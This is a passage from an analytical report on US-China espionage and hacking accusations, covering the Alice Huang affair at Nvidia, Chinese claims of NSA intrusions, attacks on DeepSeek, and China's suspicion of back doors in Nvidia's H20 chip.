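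A third story, published on 22 November and reprinted by the Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), cites several people who knew of American intelligence reports. They said Huang had been in touch with an MSS officer from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the same agency.

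Alice Huang once ran Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips. Some went to data centres in South-East Asia that served Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and American officials suspect that others were smuggled into China. The leaked intelligence reportedly includes shipping records showing the roles she and Kang played in a network of such companies. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, which would mean that most of the alleged contact with the MSS came after she left.

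"Asset" is a much looser term than "spy". It covers anyone outside an intelligence service who helps it, whether by stealing designs or passing on dinner gossip. Contact with an officer proves even less. Chinese law has required citizens to assist intelligence work since 2017, and a businesswoman who dealt in scarce American chips may not have felt free to refuse a meeting. American agencies may know what she said at those meetings and what the MSS asked of her, but the public does not, and no theft of Nvidia secrets has come to light.

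Even so, if the leaks are accurate, this case is more closely tied to the Chinese state than anything the court found about Ding or the security agencies published about distillation. It would still be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of its intentions, because a government that depends on a foreign company's chips and fears losing them has a strong reason to get close to the man who runs the company, whatever else it is planning.

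Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it would investigate Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). Four days later it announced that he had resigned as chief executive, president and director. The board called his contributions "profound", and *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason for his departure. He had first described his dealings with Alice Huang as normal contact with a customer, and later acknowledged an affair. He resigned only after a further report, about a relationship with an Nvidia subordinate, so his resignation does not confirm that Alice Huang was a spy.

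No charges against Alice Huang, Kang or Jensen Huang are publicly known, and the leaks describe Jensen Huang as the target of an operation, not a participant. According to Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang*, Nvidia says no secrets were compromised, and Beijing calls the allegations smears. Alice Huang and Kang did not respond to the New York Times, and Tatlow could not reach Alice Huang either.

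Some coverage treated the spying as fact. Moon (2026), in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*, applied "reportedly" to the recruitment but not to the spying. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* more carefully described Alice Huang as "suspected of spying". Tatlow noted that Washington had relaxed its controls on chip exports over the past year, then wrote that the MSS seemed to have achieved "a massive intelligence coup". But Nvidia had its own commercial reason to lobby for sales to China, and nobody has shown that Alice Huang changed what its chief executive asked for.

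### Congress and the president

Members of Congress acted within days. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* reported that by 8 November the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked Huang to explain his dealings with her. A first hearing was set for 18 November, and lawmakers also wanted briefings on the intelligence. Asking for information was a reasonable response to a serious accusation based on secret evidence.

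The smuggling question was older and better supported by evidence, and it gave Congress reason to question Nvidia regardless of any claims about the MSS. In June the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter asking Nvidia whether it was complying with export controls and whether its public statements about chips diverted to China were accurate. The letter cited Justice Department criminal cases, one over $160 million of chips that the defendants had exported or tried to export, and another over $510 million of diverted servers.

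Donald Trump, by contrast, made clear that he did not want to intervene, according to American officials who spoke to the New York Times. They said his advisers had told him at least twice, before the story broke, about Alice Huang's links to the MSS and her closeness to Jensen Huang. Each time he played the matter down, because he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market. After Jensen Huang resigned, Trump suggested that Nvidia might bring him back, but the board refused.

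This complicates the idea that exposure hardens views. The president heard the allegation from his own officials, in more detail than the public would get, and it seems to have changed neither his policy nor his opinion of Nvidia. He may have sensibly discounted weak evidence, or he may have been reluctant to hear bad news about a friend. Either way, he and the alarmed members of Congress were responding to much the same claim, and their reactions depended on what they already thought of Nvidia and China. His briefings also lend the leaks some support, since they suggest that officials took the intelligence seriously before they could gain any publicity from it.

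### Court filings and leaks

| Claim | What it rests on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan hid a recorder at OpenAI | Criminal complaint | Charged; jury selection due in January |
| He recorded dozens of conversations there | Prosecutors' court filings | Not yet tested at trial |
| He was working for Saudi Arabia | His Saudi contacts, and inference from them | No known charge; the judge saw no "spy story" |
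| Alice Huang was an MSS asset | Unnamed people describing intelligence reports | No known charge; Beijing denies it |
| She and Kang had a role in chip smuggling | Unnamed people describing shipping records | Under investigation |
| Nvidia lost secrets to China | No public evidence | Nvidia denies it |

Alfozan can challenge what the prosecutors say about him, and a jury will eventually decide whether they have proved it. Alice Huang has no comparable way to answer an intelligence report she cannot read, especially when the people describing it are unknown to her and chose what to reveal. The reports may be entirely correct, and several sources agreed on the main points, but those sources may all have relied on the same few documents.

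The boldest demands came earliest, before the facts were established. One day after prosecutors accused one man of eavesdropping, Luckey and Maguire called for companies to favour American citizens. Trump suggested that Nvidia reinstate its chief executive while officials were still working out how far the alleged operation went.

### When to act on a suspicion

There are good reasons to act before a court rules. Evidence of espionage often comes from intercepted messages or informants, and using it at trial would reveal how the government got it. Suspects may also be abroad, as Alice Huang may be. Trials are slow and can fail even when someone did steal, as Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts showed. An employee can copy years of research in an afternoon, so a company needs to remove a suspect's access before any conviction.

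With invented numbers, suppose the loss of a company's best research would cost it $1 billion, and moving one engineer to less sensitive work would cost $1 million. Moving the engineer is worth it if the probability p that he or she is a spy satisfies

p × $1 billion > $1 million

which is any probability above 0.1%. On these numbers the company should act on suspicions far too weak for any court.

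The same calculation could also lead the company to move many innocent people. Suppose it employs 1,000 foreign engineers, two of whom are spies. Before any investigation, each has a 0.2% chance of being a spy, which is already above the threshold. Under the rule, the company would move all 1,000, including the 998 who have done nothing wrong. The rule fails because it counts the loss of each engineer separately. Losing one costs $1 million, but a company that lost 1,000 might also lose its lead. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the innocent engineers. Surveys of Chinese-American scientists suggest that people who feel under suspicion think about leaving, and some would take their knowledge to China.

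Early action is easiest to defend when it responds to evidence about a particular person, does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and can be reversed. Locking a conference room or suspending someone's access while investigators review a recording meets these conditions. Giving preference to citizens does not, and neither does publicly accusing Alice Huang based on a leak, because she is unlikely ever to clear her name if the accusation is false.

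None of these precautions requires a view about what Beijing or Riyadh intends. A company can sensibly tighten its security over a 1% suspicion, but a government would be wrong to treat the same suspicion as proof of a rival's hostility. In the Nvidia case, the government seems to have skipped its easiest precaution, a "defensive briefing". American officials routinely give these private warnings to people whom a foreign service may be targeting, but according to the New York Times, the administration never gave Jensen Huang one about Alice Huang.

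## China's public accusations of American hacking

Chinese authorities also made accusations in these years, mostly that the NSA had hacked Chinese institutions. The four main ones, from 2022 to 2025, concern a university, two unnamed organisations, a sports event and the centre that keeps the country's official time. Officials did not name an AI laboratory as the victim in any of them. Chinese security companies and state media have also described attacks on AI companies, but with much weaker evidence that a government was responsible.

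### Northwestern Polytechnical University

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which specialises in aerospace and defence, announced in June 2022 that hackers had been sending its staff phishing emails. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that on 5 September the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a state body, blamed the NSA and also accused it of "tens of thousands" of attacks on other Chinese targets. CVERC had investigated with 360, a Chinese security company that has been under American export restrictions since 2020.

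In inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia, reviewed the Chinese reports. The investigators had found 41 hacking tools. Sixteen matched NSA tools leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, and 23 were about 97% similar to leaked ones. According to 360, the NSA had used the remaining two in other attacks. Ninety-eight percent of the attacks came between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and none came on weekends or American holidays. One hacker forgot to change a setting in a script, and the error message revealed a folder name that the investigators associated with the NSA's hacking unit.

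American companies use much the same kind of evidence to blame Chinese hackers. The main weakness of the Chinese evidence is that the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in 2016, after which anyone could use them. CVERC and 360 said they had found the same tools in break-ins at the university before the leak, which would point much more strongly to the NSA, but they gave no details. They also blanked out part of each server address, so outside analysts could not look the servers up. Lau warned that no independent source had verified the claims.

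If the NSA did hack the university, it chose an ordinary target for espionage. The US Justice Department considers the school a military university heavily involved in military research, according to The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*. The hackers allegedly took research data and details of the university's networks. The investigators did not mention AI. American officials are not known to have confirmed or denied the operation.

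### Trade secrets and the Winter Games

On 18 December 2024 CNCERT, China's national centre for internet emergencies, announced that it had dealt with two suspected American attacks, one on an institute that designs advanced materials and the other on a large technology company working on smart energy and digital information. CNCERT named neither victim. Chen, Master and Lee noted in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* that it also did not name the American agency involved. The hackers had allegedly used the institute's own software updates to put malware on more than 270 of its computers and steal trade secrets. In January CNCERT published longer reports that included some server addresses, but outsiders still could not ask the unnamed victims what had happened, and no particular American agency had to reply.

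The words "trade secrets" matter because American officials have long said their agencies do not steal to help American companies. The theft of a materials design would not by itself disprove this, since many such designs have military uses and CNCERT did not show that any American company received one. Neither victim is known to work mainly on AI.

The next accusation named individuals, which Insurance Journal's *China Says US Hacked Networks of 2025 Asian Winter Games* (2025) called an unusual step for China. On 15 April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list, accusing them of hacking during the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. The police said the agents had attacked the systems for registering athletes and managing their arrivals, as well as energy, transport, water and defence research in the surrounding province. They also said the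 University of California and Virginia Tech were involved, but did not explain how.

The police also accused the three of taking part in attacks on Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. This brings the Harbin case only slightly closer to AI than the other three cases, because the police did not say when the attacks took place, what the hackers took or whether they were interested in the chips.

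The technical evidence was thin. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the NSA had sent unknown encrypted data to certain Windows computers, and suspected that this had activated back doors already hidden in them. CVERC counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, and *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) repeats that figure, but such totals can include the automated probes that any large website receives. The police did not explain how they had identified the three people. Fortune (2025) found it unclear why the NSA would have chosen the Games, unless it expected China to loosen its internet controls for visitors. The US embassy did not respond to reporters.

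### The National Time Service Center

The most detailed accusation came on 19 October 2025, when the MSS said the NSA had been hacking the National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre, also in Xi'an, generates China's standard time. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) reports the ministry's fears that an attack on the centre could cause problems including power cuts, financial disruption and failed space launches.

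According to CNCERT's technical report, the hackers first used a flaw in the text-message service of a foreign brand of phone to monitor more than ten of the centre's staff. In September 2022 they took login details from a network administrator's phone, which they used from April 2023 to get into an office computer more than 80 times. They installed more advanced malware over the following year, and by the middle of 2024 they were attacking the firewall and the server that checks users' identities. CNCERT counted 42 tools and modules, which it sorted by whether they maintained access, built encrypted tunnels or stole data.

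CNCERT blamed the NSA partly because the data-stealing software closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform that the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. Someone else could have adapted the leaked code, but CNCERT dated the new modules to between 2016 and 2018, so some may be older than the leak, although hackers can fake such dates. The phone hacking claim has better supporting evidence from outside China. CNCERT identified the hacking as Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky documented in 2023 after finding it on its own employees' phones. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible, but Russia's security service blamed the NSA.

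This time CNCERT also published some of the server addresses in use, so outside analysts had more to check than in 2022. The Record first reported that the Chinese authorities had provided no evidence, then corrected its article. It still pointed out that no allied government or private company had backed the claim.

An NSA official told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations". The NSA would give that answer whether the accusation was true or false, so it is not evidence either way. Chinese officials may not have considered it a response, since Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained in August 2026 that the United States had never responded.

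The case has no visible connection to AI, but it is the most alarming of the four. The MSS accused the NSA of preparing to sabotage the time system, an obvious target for armed forces in a war. CNCERT described theft and an attempt to attack the precision timing network, but no damage. That account fits spying and preparation for sabotage equally well, the ambiguity Buchanan described.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

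DeepSeek limited new registrations on 27 January 2025, just after its chatbot became hugely popular worldwide, because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks". The company did not answer questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

A security expert told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that the attackers' internet addresses were "all" from the US, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025). The BBC could not verify this, according to Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025). *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia,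 which counts against the claim if it covers all the attacks. The expert may have been speaking only of attempts to guess passwords, which were one part of the attacks. In any case, an address shows where a computer is, and hackers routinely work through other people's computers.

Most of the attacks on DeepSeek could not have stolen anything. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory that had monitored them since early January, described floods of traffic meant to overload the company's servers. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* reports that two botnets (networks of hijacked devices), which XLab called HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attacks on 30 January. Password guessing could have given attackers access to DeepSeek's accounts, but no theft came to light.

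Huanqiu, the Chinese edition of the Global Times, interviewed Xiao Xinguang, the head of the security company Antiy. He said that the RapperBot and HailBot botnets both descended from Mirai, a program whose code had been public since 2016, which made it hard to trace who controlled them. He thought that RapperBot's operators were a criminal group with some American characteristics and that HailBot's were hostile to China. The article nevertheless went on to warn of "state-level" involvement.

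Xiao seems to have been right about RapperBot. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running it as a service that customers paid to knock websites offline. This makes it more likely that some of the traffic had an American origin, but less likely that the American government was behind it, because almost anyone could have been the customer. DeepSeek is the only AI company that Chinese media clearly named as a victim in these cases, and nobody has shown that a state was involved.

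### NightEagle

A hacking group that the Chinese security company QiAnXin calls NightEagle is a better candidate for American spying on Chinese AI. In July 2025 QiAnXin said that NightEagle had been stealing from Chinese organisations since 2023, in fields including chips, quantum technology, defence and AI, but did not name the victims (The Hacker News, 2025). Cimpanu (2025) reported in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT* that the hackers read emails and also went after source code repositories. One web address they used, listed by Cyber Security News, imitates an update site for ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

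QiAnXin thought the hackers were in North America because they worked only between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time. It placed them on the west coast, where those hours are 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. in winter. On the east coast, where the NSA has its headquarters, they are 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., so the schedule fits the NSA better than QiAnXin suggested. It also fits an office in Toronto or Lima, and hackers can choose to work at misleading times. QiAnXin never formally named a country. It suspected that the group had used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's email software, but Microsoft reviewed the report and found no new flaw.

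In August 2026 an unnamed expert told the Global Times that the hacking group NightEagle had begun sustained attacks on organisations using large AI models as the industry grew in China. According to the expert, the hackers had read key email accounts at one organisation for nearly a year. American agencies would have good reason to do this, since the government asked them in its 2025 AI plan to monitor foreign AI projects. The accusation is plausible but the public evidence for it is weak, and much the same is true of OpenAI's report that hackers based in China had tried to phish its staff.

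### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American AI models as dangers to the country. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he did so in China Cyberspace, the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, because such models made it faster to find software flaws and write malware. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

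Hacking was the second of six risks Chen listed. The first was the political risk that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. He also discussed espionage, American technology controls and military uses of AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article's opening, where Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers but also urges China to develop it rapidly. Much of the article is about how the Communist Party should govern AI at home.

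The fear of the two models is reasonable. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April because of its hacking ability, and the research group Epoch AI later found the model to be a real advance in exploiting software flaws. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning about advanced AI. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group included two undergraduates in Hunan, and a state agency with a stronger model could presumably do more.

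Chen's warning illustrates the security dilemma because he could write it without catching anyone. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. But the same ability can be used to find flaws to exploit, and Chinese companies could not use the model to protect themselves because Anthropic does not sell Claude to them. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou sells security software, so he gains from such fears. If China builds an equivalent, it will probably alarm Washington in turn.

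Chen did not discuss his own country's hacking. This omission would make the article look like propaganda to an American reader who believes that Chinese hackers are inside the US power grid. Chen could still be sincere about the danger, because an intelligence chief who knows what his own officers would do with such a model has more reason than most people to fear others having it.

### Grounds for alarm

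Chinese officials had good evidence of American hacking long before CVERC published any. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked the year before. The documents described an operation called Shotgiant, in which the NSA broke into Huawei's network in Shenzhen, copied source code and read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei.

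The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei was working with the Chinese army, a fair question for a country worried about buying Huawei's equipment. It also wanted to learn how to exploit that equipment so that it could spy on other countries that bought it and, if the president ordered it, attack their networks. At the time, American politicians were warning that China might use Huawei's equipment in the same way. Someone in Beijing who read the documents could reasonably conclude that the United States was already trying to do what it feared China would do.

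In 2022 the Chinese company Pangu Lab described an intrusion it had noticed in 2013 and later matched to the NSA tools in the Shadow Brokers leak. Pangu Lab counted 287 targets in 45 countries, according to Schneier on Security's *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (2022). The leaks make it easy to believe that the NSA hacked a Chinese defence university or the time centre, even without much evidence from China.

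The accusations are a poorer guide to American intentions because, as in the earlier invented example, nearly any capable state would have spied in the same position. The American government openly treats espionage as a normal part of statecraft. Preparing to disable the time system would be more serious, but the United States could intend to do so only if China attacked first.

### Answering in kind

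Pangu Lab waited nine years to publish, a delay that alarm cannot explain. The American security company SentinelOne argues that China began a media campaign after July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned its hacking. The Global Times mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, but in 2022 it mentioned the agency 24 times in connection with hacking. SentinelOne found that Chinese reports up to 2023 mostly recycled leaked American documents. In July 2023 the Global Times accused the United States of hacking earthquake sensors in Wuhan, citing a technical report that never appeared.

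SentinelOne thinks Chinese secrecy laws probably stop companies from publishing their data. Antiy, one of the companies it criticised, answered with a long rebuttal, *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*. SentinelOne's complaint dates from February 2024 and applies less to the time centre case, where CNCERT published an analysis with dates and addresses. American agencies also withhold evidence, as they did in their 2026 advisory on distillation.

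*China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up* (Weber, 2025) provides the best evidence that Beijing accuses the United States of hacking in response to accusations against China. China ignores or denies accusations that Taiwan, Japan or Germany makes alone, but makes counter-accusations against Washington when they accuse it jointly with the United States. If Chinese officials published these cases only because they feared American hacking, it should not matter who had just accused China. Weber also reports that in April 2024 CVERC misrepresented the work of two security companies to argue that Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies say broke into US infrastructure for the Chinese state, was a criminal gang. That is a reason to be cautious about CVERC's other reports, including the one on the university.

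The two countries' accusations sometimes also use the same wording. American officials accuse Volt Typhoon of "pre-positioning", or gaining access to infrastructure in peacetime to disrupt it in a war. The MSS and Lin made the same accusation against the United States over the time centre.

The timing is harder to interpret. The table sets five Chinese statements beside a prominent American move that came shortly before.

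| Chinese statement | Earlier American move | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time centre, 19 October 2025 | Advisory with allies naming three Chinese companies, 27 August | 53 days |
| Harbin, 15 April 2025 | Charges against Chinese hackers, 5 March | 41 days |
| CNCERT notice, 18 December 2024 | Sanctions on a Chinese security company over hacking, 10 December | 8 days |
| Chen's article, 13 September 2026 | Advisory on distillation, 8 September | 5 days |
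| Lin's remarks on the time centre, 27 August 2026 | Seizure of web domains used by alleged Chinese hackers, 26 August | 1 day |

American accusations are so frequent that some of these gaps mean very little. Suppose, to invent a rate, that Washington makes a major one every 60 days on average, at random times. The chance that an unrelated Chinese statement would come within d days of the last one is

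1 − e^(−d/60)

which is about 59% for 53 days and 50% for 41 days. For 8 days it is 12%, and for one day about 2%. So the Harbin and time centre gaps are what one would expect from coincidence, while the shorter ones are more suggestive. Even these need some discounting, because anyone who goes looking for an earlier American move will usually find one. The university case had no obvious trigger of this kind.

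Lin was answering a reporter's question about the American seizures, so the shortest gap can be explained without statistics. But the Global Times added the new material on NightEagle to its story about his reply, more than a year after QiAnXin first described the group.

Two of the other dates also fit China's domestic calendar. Harbin's police named the alleged agents on 15 April, National Security Education Day, when the authorities urge citizens to look out for spies. Chen's article appeared the day before the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, where the internet regulator released a new framework for governing AI. The Harbin announcement may also have had a foreign trigger. Five days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that at a meeting in December 2024 Chinese officials tacitly admitted hacking American infrastructure. OODA Loop's *China Ups Its Game against the U.S.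 by Naming Names* discusses the reported admission and the Harbin announcement together.

Alarm and retaliation probably both motivated China's accusations. Chinese investigators seem to have found real intrusions, some very likely American, and alarm would explain why they studied them so closely. The decision to publicize the intrusions, often years later, seems to have depended more on what the US government had just said and what the Chinese government wanted its citizens to hear.

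### Vigilance, new laws and limits on travel

Chinese officials have used the accusations most directly in campaigns at home. The MSS opened a public WeChat account in mid-2023 and had published four stories of captured foreign spies by early 2024. Three of the spies had allegedly worked for the United States, and American officials privately confirmed one of those cases to reporters, according to SentinelOne. Cowhig has translated other warnings from the ministry, including some about traps that foreign intelligence services set for Chinese experts abroad.

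China tightened its security laws over the same period. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 extended the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A revised state secrets law followed in May 2024, with stricter limits on jobs and foreign travel for people who have recently left secret work. Both laws came before the December 2024 notice and the two accusations of 2025, so only the university case could have influenced them, and no evidence shows that it did.

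China began replacing foreign technology even earlier, dropping some American products from government purchasing lists soon after Snowden's leaks. According to the Wall Street Journal, a September 2022 directive required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. CVERC accused the NSA of hacking the university that same month, but the directive had another obvious cause, since the United States was restricting technology sales to China and might cut off software next. Fear of spying and fear of losing supplies lead to the same purchases, so outsiders can rarely tell which was the reason. The same difficulty arises with the alleged back doors in Nvidia's chips.

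American spying may have affected China's policy on phones before the public heard about it. In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese agencies had told officials not to use iPhones for work. The foreign ministry denied that any rule banned foreign phones, but it mentioned reports of security incidents with Apple's. Kaspersky had exposed Operation Triangulation three months earlier, and the MSS described the hacked phones at the time centre two years later. If Chinese investigators had already found the break-in by September 2023, they could have acted on it without telling anyone. In that case, a count of only the measures that followed the 2025 announcement would miss the main response, the reported iPhone restriction.

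Limits on Chinese AI researchers' travel have little to do with the hacking accusations. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might give away secrets, or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. There was a similar case in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. This came soon after the attacks on DeepSeek's servers, but the company had also recently become famous and its staff valuable to foreign recruiters.

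Keeping researchers in Hangzhou may reduce leaks, but it does not stop anyone from breaking into a server there. The researchers also lose contact with colleagues abroad, and American analysts gain the same extra reason to spy that closed American laboratories would give Chinese analysts.

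## Nvidia's H20 chip and China's suspicion of back doors

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 because it was worried about what the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, might let the United States do later. It did not accuse anyone of having stolen data or broken into a network. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nobody had shown that it contained a hidden function, but in this case the fear of one had much the same effect as discovering a spy.

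### From export controls to location checks

The dispute goes back to the American chip controls of October 2022. US officials presented them as a military precaution, but a month earlier Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Chinese officials could reasonably see the controls as an attempt to hold China back.

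Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. One was the H20, which followed a tightening of the rules in October 2023. It has more memory than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but about 15% of its raw computing speed, so it is much better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

Smugglers supplied the stronger chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them reached China illegally in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, when he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales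 to China*. (Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang in late November, 11 days after his resignation, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, recounts.)

In May 2025 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required manufacturers to include tracking technology in exported chips to help detect smuggling. The bill also left open the possibility of remote "kill switches", according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that month that he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without the proper export licence. He added that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products.

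Foster was trying to enforce an existing rule, but people in Beijing learned from the same interview that an American lawmaker wanted American chips to be able to stop working in Chinese hands.

### Location checks, shut-offs and back doors

Location verification tells someone where a chip is. In one method, a server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the distance d to the chip satisfies

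d ≤ (200,000 × t) ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The method can't show who is using a chip, and a capable adversary might still fake a permitted location, for example by extracting the chip's key.

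A remote shut-off lets someone outside the data centre disable the chip. The designer could make the chip stop on command, or stop unless its electronic licence is regularly renewed. A back door is a hidden way past a system's security checks, which someone could use to copy data, change results or switch the chip off. Companies can disclose location checks and shut-offs in a contract, but a back door depends on the owner not knowing about it.

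A location check can become a way to shut off a chip. Unless a missed response has consequences, a Chinese data centre could easily defeat the check by blocking the server's messages so that the chip never responds. The chip could be designed to stop working after a missed response, but then whoever runs the server could turn it off.

A buyer can watch for location checks because the chip has to send messages over the buyer's own network. Ruling out a dormant shut-off or back door is much harder, because processors in the H20's family have about 80 billion transistors and the buyer does not have the complete designs. Testing can reveal a hidden function but can't prove there is none, since the function might wait for a secret signal. If that signal were a 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion values every second would need around 10²² years to get through all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities.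 Keeping the chips off the internet would block remote commands, but a built-in timer could still trigger a shut-off.

Nvidia cannot easily prove that the H20 has no back door either. Full designs would help inspectors, but they are among the company's most valuable secrets, and inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip exactly as designed.

### What the regulator knew

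The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume sales of the H20 chip, which the administration had blocked in April. The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting material, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

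The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technologies were "mature", TRT World reported. The lawmakers' proposals were real, but they concerned future chips. "Mature" may have meant only that engineers knew how to build such functions. The CAC named no expert, and it published no code, test result or record of an H20 doing anything suspicious.

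Some reports made the accusation firmer. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had asserted that tracking and shut-off technologies built into the H20 gave it a back-door vulnerability. Experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) were more careful, saying that such risks, "if validated", would badly damage Nvidia's global business. One of them, Pan Helin, sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry.

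Nvidia denied the accusations. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's processors "do not and should not have" back doors or kill switches. He was also addressing Washington, arguing that a control fixed in hardware is more dangerous than an optional phone-finding service because the owner can't turn it off and the maker can't easily repair its flaws. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that his example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the American government would have held a spare key.

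Nvidia's incentives are better evidence against a back door than its denial, because the discovery of a single shut-off could ruin its sales in every country that worries about American power. But those incentives would not stop an intelligence agency from tampering with chips without Nvidia's knowledge. No independent laboratory is known to have published a test that found a back door in the H20 or gave convincing grounds for ruling one out.

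Without such a test, the evidence favours Nvidia. The US government had little need for a secret shut-off in the H20, a chip it had deliberately kept weak, and the proposals in Congress suggest that lawmakers thought they still had to require one. But a Chinese official responsible for critical networks could reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of losing thousands of processors in a war.

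### Trackers hidden in shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought were at high risk of being diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers, which Dell and Super Micro had made.

The trackers were separate from the chips and could not control them. The authorities put them in selected shipments under investigation, and they had no smuggling route to trace when a company in Shenzhen bought H20s legally. The trackers are therefore very little evidence of a back door in the H20.

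The trackers were good evidence that American agencies would hide things in computer hardware without telling the buyer. Besides the break-in at Huawei, Edward Snowden's documents had already shown NSA staff opening parcels of network gear to install surveillance tools. The Reuters report came too late to have caused the summons, but people in the trade had known about trackers for some time. In a court filing that August, American investigators quoted a suspected smuggler telling a partner to look carefully for one. Chinese officials may have heard about them too.

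### Discouraging purchases

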